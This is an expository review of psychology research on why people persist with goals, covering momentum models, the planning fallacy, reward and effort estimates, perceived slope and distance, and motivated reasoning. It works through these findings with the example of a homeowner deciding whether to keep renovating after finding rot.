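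The result with children is more provisional. Chu and Schulz were still collecting data when they reported on 42 of a planned 60 children in the main experiment and 21 of a planned 41 in the follow-up. They also acknowledge that people might feel a special loyalty to an animal they have promised to help. A better test would assign people a goal at random, which would remove the preference for that goal, and then offer them an easier goal.

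### Momentum

In the fishing task, switching means losing everything in the net. Aenugu and O'Doherty wanted to know whether people persist too long with a goal when they lose nothing by switching. In their card game, players collect tokens for three suits: cat, hat and car. Seven tokens complete a suit and earn 10 points. In each round, the player picks a card for one suit and may get a token. Players keep their tokens when they switch to another suit.

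The odds change every 30 rounds, and players are told each time. In one kind of 30-round block, the best suit has an 80% chance of giving a token and the other two have 20%. The best suit always changes from one block to the next. Suppose a player has five car tokens and one hat token when the odds change, and the chance is now 20% for cars and 80% for hats. The player needs two more cars, which would take 2 / 0.2 = 10 rounds on average, or six more hats, which would take 6 / 0.8 = 7.5. The player should go for hats and return to cars when their odds improve.

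Participants tended to do the opposite. Aenugu and O'Doherty compared them with a simulated player that looks ahead and picks the suit it expects to finish soonest, given the odds. In the roughly 40% of rounds where this player would not have chosen the fullest suit, participants chose the fullest suit more often than the one the player preferred. The further ahead the fullest suit was, the more they favoured it. They completed fewer suits as a result, especially in blocks where one suit had much better odds than the others.

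The researchers told a new group of 67 people the odds in each block, but not which suit was best. This group did better and favoured the fullest suit less, though it still fell well short of the simulated player. Only part of the bias therefore seems to come from not realising how much the odds differ.

To explain the rest, Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum:

momentum = progress accrued × current rate of progress

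Progress is the fraction of the goal completed. In the example, the car suit has a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the hat suit 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11, so momentum favours the car suit even though it will take longer to finish. The analogy is with physics, where momentum is mass times velocity and a heavy object is hard to stop.

In practice players have to learn the rate by experience, which adds a second source of persistence. In the full model, the value of a goal is *Q* = *vm* + *b*, where *m* is progress, *v* is the estimated rate, and *b* is a term that lets the value change when progress is zero. After each round the model compares the goal's new value with its old one:

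δ = γ*Q*(new) − *Q*(old)

It then adds αδ*m* to *v* and αδ to *b*, where α is the speed of learning. Because γ is slightly below 1, a round without a token makes δ negative and the value falls gradually. A suit that has often produced tokens therefore keeps some of its old value for a while after its odds get worse.

The researchers fitted this model and several others to people's choices. The alternatives included a player who looks ahead but learns the odds badly, a mixture of looking ahead and favouring the fullest suit, and a player who finds the best-paying suit and sticks with it. Every model also included a cost of switching and a tendency to repeat recent choices, so momentum could improve the fit only by explaining something beyond those. The momentum model fitted best overall, but not for everyone. In the first experiment, it fitted 72% of the 44 participants better than the model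 that sticks with the best-paying suit. In the group who knew the odds, the figure was 58%, and the people it fitted less well completed more suits.

The model of a player who looks ahead but learns badly also reproduced most of the patterns, so the researchers designed a further experiment, with 39 people, to separate it from the momentum model. The suits now needed four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cat tokens and six of eight car tokens is two tokens short of finishing either suit, but has completed a larger fraction of the car suit. Once fitted to people's choices, the model that looks ahead favoured the short suit, but the participants did not. The momentum model matched their choices better, though it did not fully capture their tendency to avoid the six-token suit when the odds were close.

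Aenugu and O'Doherty also simulated how well momentum performs. When the odds drifted gradually, a player using momentum did almost as well as one who looked ahead, with much less calculation. The momentum player fell behind when the odds reversed suddenly, as they do when someone discovers rot in the joists.

The same group has since tested the model in a brain-imaging study. Aenugu (2026), in *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior*, reports that momentum also accounted for the choices of 29 people who could move freely between larger goals and the steps towards them.

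### The cost of changing one's mind-set-up

A person who changes goals also has to change how they think about the situation. The homeowner who gives up the renovation to buy another house has to switch from thinking about plaster and joists to thinking about surveys and mortgages. If that switch is hard, sticking with a slightly worse goal may save effort.

Molinaro, Lidayan and Collins (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias*, tested this idea with a task in which the rewards encouraged people to switch goals. The goals came in pairs that shared a rule for deciding what to do. The 67 participants persisted too long, as in the other studies. When they switched, they preferred a goal with the same rule. This preference was stronger in people who slowed down more after a change of rule than after a change of goal that kept the rule.

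This is early evidence. An earlier abstract reported the same findings in 29 people and planned further samples of 100. More importantly, the results concern where people go when they switch, and do not yet show that the effort of changing rules keeps them from switching.

Some goals call for speed and others for caution, and *Control adjustment costs limit goal flexibility* (2026) argues that the cost of adjusting between such states limits how flexibly people change goals. Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool (2026) note that much less is known about shifts within a single task, as when a proofreader goes from skimming an article to hunting for typos. Moving from octopus to crab is also such a shift, since the rule for filling the net stays the same.

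### Telling the explanations apart

The findings so far bear on the three explanations differently.

| Finding | Narrowed attention | Momentum | Cost of changing representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep a costlier goal before starting it (Chu and Schulz) | Fits, if attention narrows at the moment of choice | Does not fit, since progress is zero | Fits poorly, since the two tasks are so alike |
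| Temptation fades faster than frustration (Holton and colleagues) | Fits | Fits in part | Does not fit |
| People go back to a fuller suit after leaving it (Aenugu and O'Doherty) | Unclear | Fits | Does not fit |
| People prefer a new goal with the same rule (Molinaro and colleagues) | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

Momentum only partly explains the temptation finding. The formula multiplies the rate by progress, so changes in the current offer matter more as the net fills, which would keep frustration powerful. But a rival catch always starts from an empty net, so its momentum is close to zero however much crab there is. Temptation should therefore hardly work at any stage, but it worked well early on. Aenugu and O'Doherty tested the model only on their own game, and it might need a different way of valuing goals not yet started to work in the fishing task.

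The effort of changing representations doesn't readily explain the same finding either, but for a different reason. If switching from octopus to crab always takes the same effort, that effort acts as a fixed bonus for staying, which affects temptation and frustration equally.

Participants often went back to the suit with the most tokens after leaving it, which is hard to explain by their current goal alone. A person who has moved on to hats should be attending to hats, and going back to cars brings the drawbacks of switching again. Attention could still explain the return if a nearly complete suit draws the eye even after the player has left it. This is possible because players could see their progress on all three suits throughout, but Aenugu and O'Doherty did not measure where people looked.

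The explanations may also overlap. In the doctoral thesis *Building Agency*, Aenugu suggests that switching costs could arise from the way commitment builds up, in which case momentum and switching costs would not be competing explanations. Attention could also be part of how momentum works, if people pay more attention to a goal as they make progress on it.

With only 30 people, the fishing study may have been too small to detect some effects, such as fading in the anterior cingulate cortex, which it did not find. The model comparisons in the card game used more people and hundreds of choices from each, but they show only which of the tested models fits best, and an untested model might fit better.

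Molinaro and colleagues have proposed an experiment that would help. They predict that people will persist longer with a goal when the alternatives follow a different rule from it than when they follow the same rule. If progress and available rewards are equal in both cases, neither momentum nor narrowed attention gives an obvious reason to expect a difference.

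## Does an engaged goal make effort and cost look smaller?

In the mindset experiments, planning made people more hopeful about their chances. It may also make the work ahead look smaller, which would matter just as much to the homeowner's decision.

Underestimating a cost can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Suppose a goal is worth 100 and would cost 110 to reach. Someone who knows the true cost turns it down because they would lose 10. Someone whose estimate is 20% too low puts the cost at 88, expects to gain 12, and goes ahead. The same error does no harm if the true cost is 60, because the goal is worth pursuing anyway, or if it is 150, because the estimate of 120 is still more than the goal is worth. It changes the decision only when the true cost is between 100 and 125.

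The renovation falls in this range. After the rot, the remaining work costs 70,000 euros and continuing is worth 60,000 on average. An owner who underestimates the cost by 20% expects to pay 56,000, so they continue.

Researchers have studied four judgements that bear on cost: how long people expect a task to take, how much effort they expect it to need, how distant or steep the ground ahead looks, and how much progress they think they have made. People can get one wrong without getting the others wrong. The evidence that an engaged goal distorts these judgements is much better for some than for others.

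### Predicted time

People often underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they have done many similar ones. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) describes a 1970 study in which engineers forecast how long planned overhauls would take. The work took longer than the upper limit of the range they were 95% sure of.

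Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. When predicting their own times, they thought about how they would do the work and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them before. They also blamed past delays on one-off causes, which made those delays seem irrelevant.

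Engagement may explain why people predict differently for themselves than for others, since only the person doing the task has adopted the goal. But that person also knows the plan in more detail, and a detailed plan might make anyone optimistic, committed or not.

Experiments on mindsets deal with this problem better because the researchers assign people to plan or deliberate. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction and Task Accomplishment* (Brandstätter, Giesinger and colleagues, 2015) reports two. In the first, with 151 people, planners expected to complete their personal goals sooner than deliberators did. In the second, with 78 people, everyone had to return a report, and the researchers varied how motivated they were to do so. Among the less motivated, planners again expected to finish sooner. Among the highly motivated, the two groups made similar predictions.

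The planners' predictions were no less accurate than the deliberators', because the planners also returned the report earlier. What matters for bias is the error:

error = actual time − predicted time

If deliberators predict 10 days and take 14, while planners predict 7 and take 11, the planners are more optimistic, but both groups underestimate by 4 days. Brandstätter and colleagues conclude that planning raises motivation, which shortens the prediction and leaves the bias unchanged. The study had only about 20 people in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

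### Rewards for finishing quickly

If motivation leads people to predict that they will finish sooner, a reward for speed should do the same. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald tested this in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions* (1997). People who expected a tax refund were more optimistic about how soon they would file their tax return than people who did not. People expecting a refund may differ from other taxpayers in other ways, but the researchers also found more optimism among people they had offered money for finishing a task quickly.

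MacDonald's thesis, which Buehler supervised, shows how such experiments work. Sixty students made short words from the letters of longer ones, such as "trim" and "toga" from "histogram". After two timed rounds, they predicted how long a third would take. They knew that the rounds varied in difficulty in no particular order, so the average of their first two times was a sensible forecast. One group heard that the three fastest students would each win $25, another that the three most accurate predictors would, a third heard both offers, and a fourth heard neither. A second experiment used the same prizes, but only half of the students were told their earlier times.

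In the second experiment, the prize for speed led students to predict shorter times, but it also made them finish faster, much as planning did in the report experiment. The prize for accuracy did not reliably help. It made the optimistic bias worse in the first experiment, mainly because students worked more slowly after making their predictions, but not in the second.

The students' spoken thoughts suggest a reason for the shorter predictions. Students competing for accuracy were more likely to average their past times, while those competing for speed were more likely to dismiss them and expect to improve. This is motivated reasoning, but the expectation was partly right, since they did speed up.

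MacDonald also describes a study by Byram that comes closer to engaging a goal. People first estimated how long a task would take without knowing whether they would have to do it. When they came to the laboratory to do it, they gave an even shorter estimate. Becoming committed to the task may have shortened their estimates, but thinking about it a second time could also have done so.

Someone who says "I'll be done by Friday" is making a prediction and also setting a target, and the target can affect when they finish. According to *On the psychology of self-prediction*, people give too much weight to the goals on their minds when they make a prediction. This could explain why planners and people offered a reward for speed predict shorter times. But a shorter prediction is not necessarily less accurate, because the target can also make people finish sooner. To show that engagement makes people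 misjudge time, a study has to show that it shortens the prediction by more than it shortens the work.

The homeowner has less power to make a prediction come true, because working at weekends will speed up the plastering but will not make the replacement joists arrive sooner. If an engaged goal shortens time predictions for every part of the work, the errors should be largest for the parts that the owner cannot hurry, though none of these experiments tested that.

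### Predicted effort

Most of the evidence on mindsets concerns time or the chance of success rather than effort. In *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior*, Armor and Taylor (2003) asked people about their expectations of a task that the researchers had chosen. People who had deliberated about whether to take part were more pessimistic about the task than people who had imagined carrying out a plan to complete it. Because both groups judged the same task, the planners cannot have been more hopeful just because they had picked an easier project. But expecting to do well at a task is different from expecting it to take little effort, since someone can be confident about finishing a marathon and still expect it to hurt.

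Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione (2022) ran the best test of predicted effort, reported in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, and found that a treadmill run looked harder when it paid more. They had expected it to look easier, because they thought people would focus on an attractive goal and overlook some of the effort needed to reach it.

The first experiment had 22 participants who exercised regularly. They ran at various speeds and slopes, then watched animations of a cartoon runner and practised estimating how much energy each route would take. The researchers told them the right answer after each practice estimate. In each of the main task's 108 trials, participants saw a reward of between one cent and five euros, then a two-minute route. They chose between running that route for the money and doing an easy run for nothing, then estimated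 the energy the route would take. After every 18 choices, the computer picked one of them at random and the participant had to carry it out.

The researchers paired rewards with routes so that a route's reward was unrelated to its difficulty, and they paid participants a bonus for accurate estimates. Participants estimated well, with an average accuracy of 82%, but they thought routes with higher rewards would take more energy. The effect was small. One step up the six-step reward scale raised the estimate by about 13% as much as one step up in real difficulty.

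### Why a valuable goal looked harder

Bioud and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 24 new participants, to distinguish between several explanations. This time participants watched a slot machine pick the route and the reward independently, so they could see that the two were unrelated. In some rounds they ran to avoid losing money. Music played during most of the animations, and participants later rated how stirring they found each piece.

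| Explanation for the higher estimates | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People treat a high reward as a sign of hard work | The effect disappears with the slot machine, or is larger in people who believe that effort pays | The effect remained and was unrelated to this belief |
| A reward puts people in a good mood, which raises the estimate | Possible losses lower the estimate | Possible losses raised it |
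| A reward excites people, and they mistake excitement for expected effort | Stirring music raises the estimate | Music made no difference |
| People confuse the effort they are willing to make with the effort the route needs | Gains and losses both raise the estimate | Both raised it |

The evidence against the first and third explanations is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers used a single question, answered by 24 people, to measure the belief that effort brings results. Participants rated the music after the main task, so it may not have excited them much while they were judging routes. The finding about losses is stronger, because a good mood should have produced the opposite result.

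Bioud and colleagues describe two ways in which people might confuse what they are willing to do with what the route needs. In one, people work out a maximum budget, which is the most energy they would spend for the reward:

budget = (*E*₀^α + *R*^ρ / *c*)^(1/α)

Here *E*₀ is the energy that the easy run takes, *R* is the reward and *c* is how unpleasant the person finds effort. The exponent α describes how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant, and ρ how quickly extra money becomes less exciting. A bigger reward gives a bigger budget. The estimate then mixes the real cost with the budget. Leaving out two constants that describe how people use the rating scale, it is:

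estimate = γ × real cost + (1 − γ) × budget

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a route really takes 50 units of energy. If the reward is five euros and the person would spend up to 100 units to get it, the estimate is 45 + 10 = 55. If the reward is ten cents and the person would spend only 40, the estimate is 45 + 4 = 49.

In the other version, people work out the best amount of energy to spend, assuming that a little more effort makes success more likely. That is true of most tasks but not of a treadmill, where the machine sets the pace. A more valuable reward makes more extra effort worthwhile, so the estimate rises in this version too. Together, the two versions fitted people's estimates and choices better than simple formulas that added the reward to the real cost, but the data could not distinguish between them.

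Bioud and colleagues conclude that the bias could lead people to give up valuable goals that take less effort than they seem to. In the budget version, this holds only for routes that are worth running. The estimate always falls between the real effort and the budget, so a route that takes less effort than the budget looks harder than it is, and a route that takes more looks easier. In the example, the five-euro route seems to take 55 instead of 50, which is still well below the budget of 100. Without the two constants, the bias never moves a route from one side of the budget to the other, but it makes the choice closer, and people make more mistakes when a choice is close.

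In the decision described at the start of this section, the maximum budget is 100 and the true cost is 110. With γ at 0.9, the estimated cost would be 109, so the person would still turn the goal down. Something other than this model would be needed to bring the estimate down to 88.

### Valuing a goal and being engaged in it

The treadmill result does not directly contradict the claim about engaged goals. Participants spent most of each round weighing offers and had not yet adopted a goal, like a homeowner still deciding whether to renovate.

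People did give their estimates after choosing, though, so those who accepted a run had in some sense taken it on. The effect of reward was about the same whether people had accepted or declined. In the first experiment it was 2.4 points for accepted runs and 2.0 for declined runs, and in the second it was 3.9 and 4.8 for gains. A goal that someone has just turned down cannot be engaged, so the effect does not require an engaged goal. Accepting a run did not reverse the effect either. The figure for declined runs in the second experiment comes from only 11 people, because many of the others accepted almost every run.

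This comparison shows whether reward affects estimates differently after a yes than after a no, but not whether saying yes lowers the estimate overall. Comparing accepted and declined runs directly would not show this either, because people accept the runs that look easy to them. Accepting was also a weak commitment, since each run had only a one in 18 chance of taking place.

The results on time and effort may also be compatible, because a reward raises the effort people intend to make and their predictions change to match. A student who wants a prize for speed plans to work harder, and so expects to finish sooner. A runner offered five euros is ready to work harder, and so expects a harder run. Someone with an engaged goal could therefore expect the work to be both quicker and more tiring. If so, combining time and effort into one measure of "cost" would hide two errors that partly cancel.

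Two experiments measured how hard people felt they were working during exercise. Both compared people who had a goal with people who had the same goal and an if-then plan for reaching it. In *That Escalated Quickly*, 62 people kept their muscles tensed for as long as they could. Those who had planned to ignore the strain lasted 8.5 minutes on average and the others 7.5, a difference that could easily be chance, and the planners' feeling of exertion climbed more steeply. In *Implicit Theories about Athletic Ability Modulate the Effects of If-Then Planning on Performance in a Standardized Endurance Task*, which tested 60 people, those with and without a plan reported the same exertion. Planning did not make effort feel smaller in either experiment. Neither had a group without a goal, so they don't show whether having a goal does.

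### Distance and slope

Some psychologists argue that goals change what people see as well as what they expect. Balcetis and Dunning (2007), in *Cognitive Dissonance and the Perception of Natural Environments*, asked students to walk across campus in an embarrassing costume. Students who felt they had freely chosen the task judged the distance shorter than students who felt they had no choice. In a second experiment, the task was to push themselves up a hill while kneeling on a skateboard, and students who felt they had chosen it judged the hill less steep.

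Balcetis and Dunning attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having done something that conflicts with one's beliefs or wishes. A person who has freely agreed to something unpleasant can reduce the discomfort by seeing it as less unpleasant. These experiments come closest to testing the claim that an engaged goal makes cost look smaller, because both groups had the same task and differed only in their feeling of having chosen it.

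*Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (Keric and Sebanz, 2021) reviews the larger literature on effort and perception to which these experiments belong. The main theory in that literature, developed by Dennis Proffitt, is that people see the world partly in terms of the energy it would take to act in it. In studies supporting the theory, people who were tired, unfit or wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper than others did. Critics reply that such studies may show how people answer questions rather than how things look to them.

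Durgin and colleagues (2009) tested this criticism. If a researcher hands someone a heavy backpack and asks how steep a hill is, the person can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. So Durgin and colleagues fitted electrodes around participants' ankles and told them that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity. Participants who believed this gave the same slope estimates as people without a backpack. In a later study, participants were told why they were carrying the backpack and asked to ignore it, and again it had no effect on their estimates.

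Defenders of the theory replied that these experiments put their own pressures on people's answers. The backpack with the equipment was noisy, which may have drawn attention to it, and telling people to ignore the weight may have pushed their answers the other way. Defenders can also cite a study in which people judged slopes gentler after a drink containing calories than after a placebo. People can't see the calories, so the study's purpose is harder to guess. A 2020 meta-analysis also found that effort affects distance estimates, but a meta-analysis cannot remove a flaw that many of its studies share.

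Keric and Sebanz tried to settle the question with cover stories that were believable but not distracting. They told 19 people that the study was about how stable some shelves were. Participants estimated the height of a shelf and then put a light, medium or heavy weight on it. One person guessed the purpose, and among the other 18, the weight made no difference to the estimates. In the next two experiments, people estimated a distance before crossing it. Some walked and others hopped on one leg, or they carried either an empty backpack or a heavy one, and effort again made no difference to the estimates.

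In a fourth experiment, Keric and Sebanz dropped the cover story and did not ask people to cross the distance, and this time people with heavy backpacks judged it longer. This fits poorly with Proffitt's theory that people see distances in terms of the energy needed to cross them, because the effect should then be strongest when they are about to cross. But the experiment changed two things at once, so we can't conclude that dropping the cover story made the difference.

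The shelf experiment also provides weaker evidence of no effect than Keric and Sebanz suggest. They report Bayes factors of about 7 to 11 in favour of no difference, meaning the data were 7 to 11 times as likely if weight had no effect as under the alternative they tested. With 18 people, their test cannot give a figure much above 4, even if the groups' estimates are identical. It gives 11 for about 160 pairs of estimates, which is 18 people times nine trials. They seem to have counted each trial as if it came from a different person.

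The objection about guessing applies less directly to Balcetis and Dunning. Every student in the costume experiment faced the same walk in the same outfit, and feeling free to refuse seems unlikely to have suggested to students that the campus should look smaller. Durgin's experiments also tested whether a burden makes a hill look steeper, while Balcetis and Dunning studied the effect of a choice. The backpack experiments therefore don't undermine their result, but the result doesn't show that the students saw anything differently. A student who has agreed to wear a hat covered in fruit may say the walk is short to avoid looking foolish.

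An owner can decide about a renovation without settling this dispute. The remaining cost is in the builder's quote, and nothing there obviously corresponds to a misjudged slope.

### Perceived progress

People in the middle of a project can also misjudge how much of it they have done, and so how much is left. Huang, Zhang and Broniarczyk argue in *So Near and Yet So Far* (2012) that these errors keep people working. Early on, people exaggerate their progress, which makes the goal look reachable. Near the end, they play it down, which makes the remaining gap look bigger and keeps them from easing off. Four studies supported both predictions.

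If this is right, an engaged goal makes the remaining work look smaller than it is at first and larger than it is later. Suppose a project needs 100 hours. Someone who has worked 20 hours but feels they have done 30 expects 70 more instead of 80. Someone who has worked 80 hours but feels they have done 70 expects 30 more instead of 20. The homeowner would be most likely to underestimate the remaining work in the early months, when there is least to lose by stopping.

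The same pattern could arise because people tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, whatever they are judging. The runners in the treadmill study overestimated the difficulty of the easiest routes and underestimated that of the hardest. A person who pulls every estimate towards the middle will overstate early progress and understate late progress, even without any wish to stay motivated. If motivation contributes, the pattern should be stronger in people who are committed to the goal than in people who do not care about it.

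Misjudged progress is also unlikely to explain the persistence in the fishing and card games. Players could see exactly how far they had got, and playing down their progress near the end would have made them more willing to switch.

### The form of the claim that survives

The claim that an engaged goal makes effort and cost look smaller holds up best for time. People who have planned how to reach a goal expect to finish sooner than people who are still deliberating, at least when they were not already highly motivated. People with something to gain from speed also expect to finish sooner. Some of this optimism is justified because they do work faster, and there is little evidence that planning makes their predictions less accurate. Underestimating how long a task will take, known as the planning fallacy, is a real and harmful error, but people who are still deliberating make it too.

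There is no good evidence that being engaged in a goal lowers people's estimates of the effort it takes, and the best-controlled study found that a more valuable goal looks slightly harder. A direct test would offer everyone the same run for the same money, flip a coin to decide who is signed up, and then ask both groups how much energy the run would take. Without the coin flip, the groups would differ because people accept the runs that look easy to them.

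Until someone runs such a test, we shouldn't assume that the owner with the rotten joists is carrying on because the remaining work looks 20% cheaper than it is. They may know the cost fairly accurately and still read the evidence about it selectively, for example by ringing the builder who gave the lowest quote and not the surveyor who found the rot.

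## How an engaged goal shapes the search for evidence

An owner who wants their house finished also wants finishing it to be worth the money, and that wish can affect how they look for evidence. They may ring the cheapest builder and avoid the surveyor without trying to fool anyone. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

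The owner's engaged goal is to finish the house, whereas the wish is to reach a particular conclusion about it. Most participants in experiments on motivated reasoning have taken a position or would like something to be true, but few are halfway through a project. The findings therefore apply to engaged goals only if pursuing a goal creates such a wish.

### Wanting a particular conclusion

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gives the standard account. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. In Kunda's view, both kinds of goal work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses.

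In one memory study, some participants came to believe that introversion was desirable, and others that extraversion was. Everyone then recalled events from their own lives that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Those who wanted to be introverted recalled introverted behaviour first and recalled more of it.

The evidence that a goal affects which rules people search for when they reason is less clear. In one puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. People usually ignore how common green cars are when they estimate the chance that the witness is right. Participants who answered as if they were the green car company's lawyer gave lower estimates when green cars were rare. They may have searched for a rule that helped their client, or they may just have thought harder.

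People can't believe whatever they like, according to Kunda, because they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Klein and Kunda (1989) showed participants someone with a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected to be his partner in a quiz rated him better at history than did those who expected to play against him. But even the future opponents rated him above average. They justified their lower rating by deciding that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it.

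Kunda mostly left out research on how people choose what information to look at. But a homeowner can't answer the question from memory and needs quotes, surveys and advice. Bias can affect which sources they consult, how much weight they give each one, and when they stop looking.

### What one-sided reading does to a belief

Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that the house is or isn't worth finishing, so the odds are 1 to 1. There are eight independent reports to read, four favourable and four unfavourable. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report would be if the house were worth finishing than if it were not. Each favourable report has a ratio of 2 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/2. To update the odds, the owner multiplies:

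new odds = old odds × the likelihood ratio of each report

All eight reports together leave the odds unchanged, since 2⁴ × (1/2)⁴ = 1. An owner who reads only the four favourable reports and one unfavourable one gets 2⁴ × 1/2 = 8, and so thinks the odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%, that the house is worth finishing.

The owner read each report correctly and multiplied correctly, but mistakenly treated the five reports as a fair sample. The four-to-one split came from the owner's own choices about which reports to read. The three unread reports would have brought the odds back to 1 to 1.

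### Which sources people open

Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001) tested this kind of choice in Munich in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*. Students read about whether German health insurance should pay for alternative medicine, which was being debated politically at the time, and made a preliminary decision. They could then ask for any of 16 one-page articles by experts, half of which supported their decision. A two-sentence summary showed which side each article took. In earlier experiments of this kind, people had chosen from a complete list. Jonas and colleagues gave some students the complete list and showed others the summaries one or two at a time, which is closer to how people come across information in everyday life.

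| Experiment | How students saw the summaries | Supporting articles requested | Opposing articles requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (36 students) | All together | 3.17 | 2.39 |
| First | In pairs | 5.28 | 2.94 |
| Second (60 students) | All together | 3.37 | 2.33 |
| Second | One at a time | 5.57 | 2.80 |
| Fourth (60 students) | All together | 2.33 | 1.27 |
| Fourth | One at a time | 5.13 | 2.07 |
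| Fourth, rating each article first | All together | 3.13 | 1.73 |
| Fourth, rating each article first | One at a time | 2.60 | 1.53 |

Students preferred supporting articles in every condition, and the gap was widest when they saw the summaries one or two at a time. These students asked for about as many opposing articles as students who saw the complete list, but for many more supporting ones. If the articles were as strong as the reports in the example, the average gap in the first experiment would move an undecided reader to odds of about 5 to 1 for the supported side when the summaries were shown in pairs, and 1.7 to 1 when they were shown all together.

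Students may have favoured their own side because they wanted to be balanced but lost track of what they had already chosen. In the third experiment, 17 students saw eight summaries one at a time, then got a sheet showing which articles they had requested, then chose from eight more on a single list. They still favoured their own side as much as before.

Jonas and colleagues think that seeing items one at a time makes people compare each one with their decision, and that returning to the decision repeatedly makes them more committed to it. In the fourth experiment, they asked some students to rate, before choosing, how credible and persuasive each article was likely to be. This directed attention to the articles, and the extra bias from seeing items one at a time disappeared. Without the ratings, students who saw the summaries one at a time reported stronger commitment to their decision than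 those who saw the full list (8.4 against 6.3 on a ten-point scale), but the two groups were equally confident that the decision was right.

Differences in commitment statistically explained part of the effect. However, the researchers measured commitment after students had requested articles, and requesting many supporting articles may itself make people feel more committed.

The choice of topic is a bigger problem. Only 16 of the 173 students in the four experiments opposed paying for alternative medicine. In the second and fourth experiments, the nine opponents requested more articles that opposed their view than articles that supported it, so students on both sides preferred articles sympathetic to alternative medicine. Perhaps they found those articles more interesting. That would explain some of the overall preference, but it less easily explains why the preference depended on how the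 summaries were presented.

The wider literature also shows a preference for supporting information. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.36. Under the paper's method of converting counts into *d*, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, so about two-thirds of people choosing between one supporting and one opposing article would take the supporting one.

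Results varied widely around the average, and some groups strongly preferred opposing information. The bias was stronger in people committed to their view. Hart and colleagues counted people as highly committed if, among other things, they had freely put a lot of time or effort into something, which fits the homeowner.

In three studies reported in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, an earlier preference did not affect which information people selected, but it did affect how favourably they judged that information. Participants said they had aimed for a balance of positive and negative information. Selective reading, though common, therefore does not occur in every setting, and people can search evenly and still end up with a one-sided view.

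People working on a practical task can still favour evidence that supports their decision. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* describes an epidemic-response exercise in which 17 participants first decided how to allocate resources and then chose further datasets. On average, they picked 2.94 datasets that supported their decision and 1.82 that went against it, although the decision rested on biased data.

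### How people weigh what they find

In the fourth Munich experiment, students who rated the articles from their summaries thought the supporting ones were more credible (6.5 against 4.3 out of 10) and much more persuasive (6.3 against 3.1). A pretest had found that the arguments on the two sides were about equally strong. Students may therefore have requested supporting articles partly because they expected them to be better.

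A biased reader can reach the wrong conclusion even after reading all the evidence. Suppose the owner reads all eight reports but discounts the four unfavourable ones, treating each as having a likelihood ratio of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The odds come to 2⁴ × (2/3)⁴, or about 3 to 1 in favour, even though the evidence was exactly balanced.

In a classic study reviewed by Kunda, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Participants criticised the methods of whichever study disagreed with them, for reasons such as a small sample, and ended up holding their original view more strongly. But they did this only after receiving a list of criticisms and replies. After reading a single study without the list, both sides moved towards its conclusion. This fits Kunda's view that people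 accept unwelcome evidence when they have no argument against it.

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, found a similar bias in a task where nobody had a reason to care about the answer. Participants watched moving dots and judged which side of a reference direction they were heading, or saw a series of numbers and judged whether the average was above or below 50. They then saw a second batch of evidence and estimated the overall average. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* explains how the researchers measured the bias. They modelled each estimate as:

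estimate = *w*₁ × first batch + *w*₂ × second batch + noise

They fitted the weights separately for trials where the second batch agreed with the participant's first judgement and for trials where it disagreed. The bias is the difference between the two values of *w*₂.

For example, suppose the first batch averages 54 and the participant answers "above 50". If the second batch averages 44, the correct overall average is 49. The first batch is 4 above 50 and the second is 6 below, so someone who gives the first a weight of 0.5 but the contradictory second only 0.4 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4, and answers 49.6. If the second batch instead averages 56, the correct average is 55, but someone who gives that batch a weight of 0.6 answers 55.6, so in both cases the error is upwards, in favour of the first judgement.

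Discover's *How Your Brain Lies with Confirmation Bias* reports that, after making a judgement, participants gave extra weight to evidence that agreed with them and less to evidence that did not, so the data did not fit the explanation that people pay less attention to everything once they have answered.

*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, a later brain-imaging study, found no sign that the sensory parts of the brain represented contradictory evidence less precisely than supporting evidence. But the contradictory evidence had less influence on the next decision. The fishing task gave a similar hint, since some brain activity still reflected the value of switching when the net was nearly full. An owner with the same bias would understand the surveyor's letter but make too little use of it.

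### When people stop looking

People usually have to decide for themselves when they have enough evidence. Hausmann and Läge (2008) argue in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* that people search until they are confident enough, and that how confident they need to be varies between people. Someone who wants a particular answer may need less confidence to settle on that answer than on the alternative.

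Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, gave students a fake medical test. The students put saliva on a strip of paper to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those facing bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again. A wish to be healthy would explain this, but so would expecting to be healthy, because it makes sense to double-check a surprising result.

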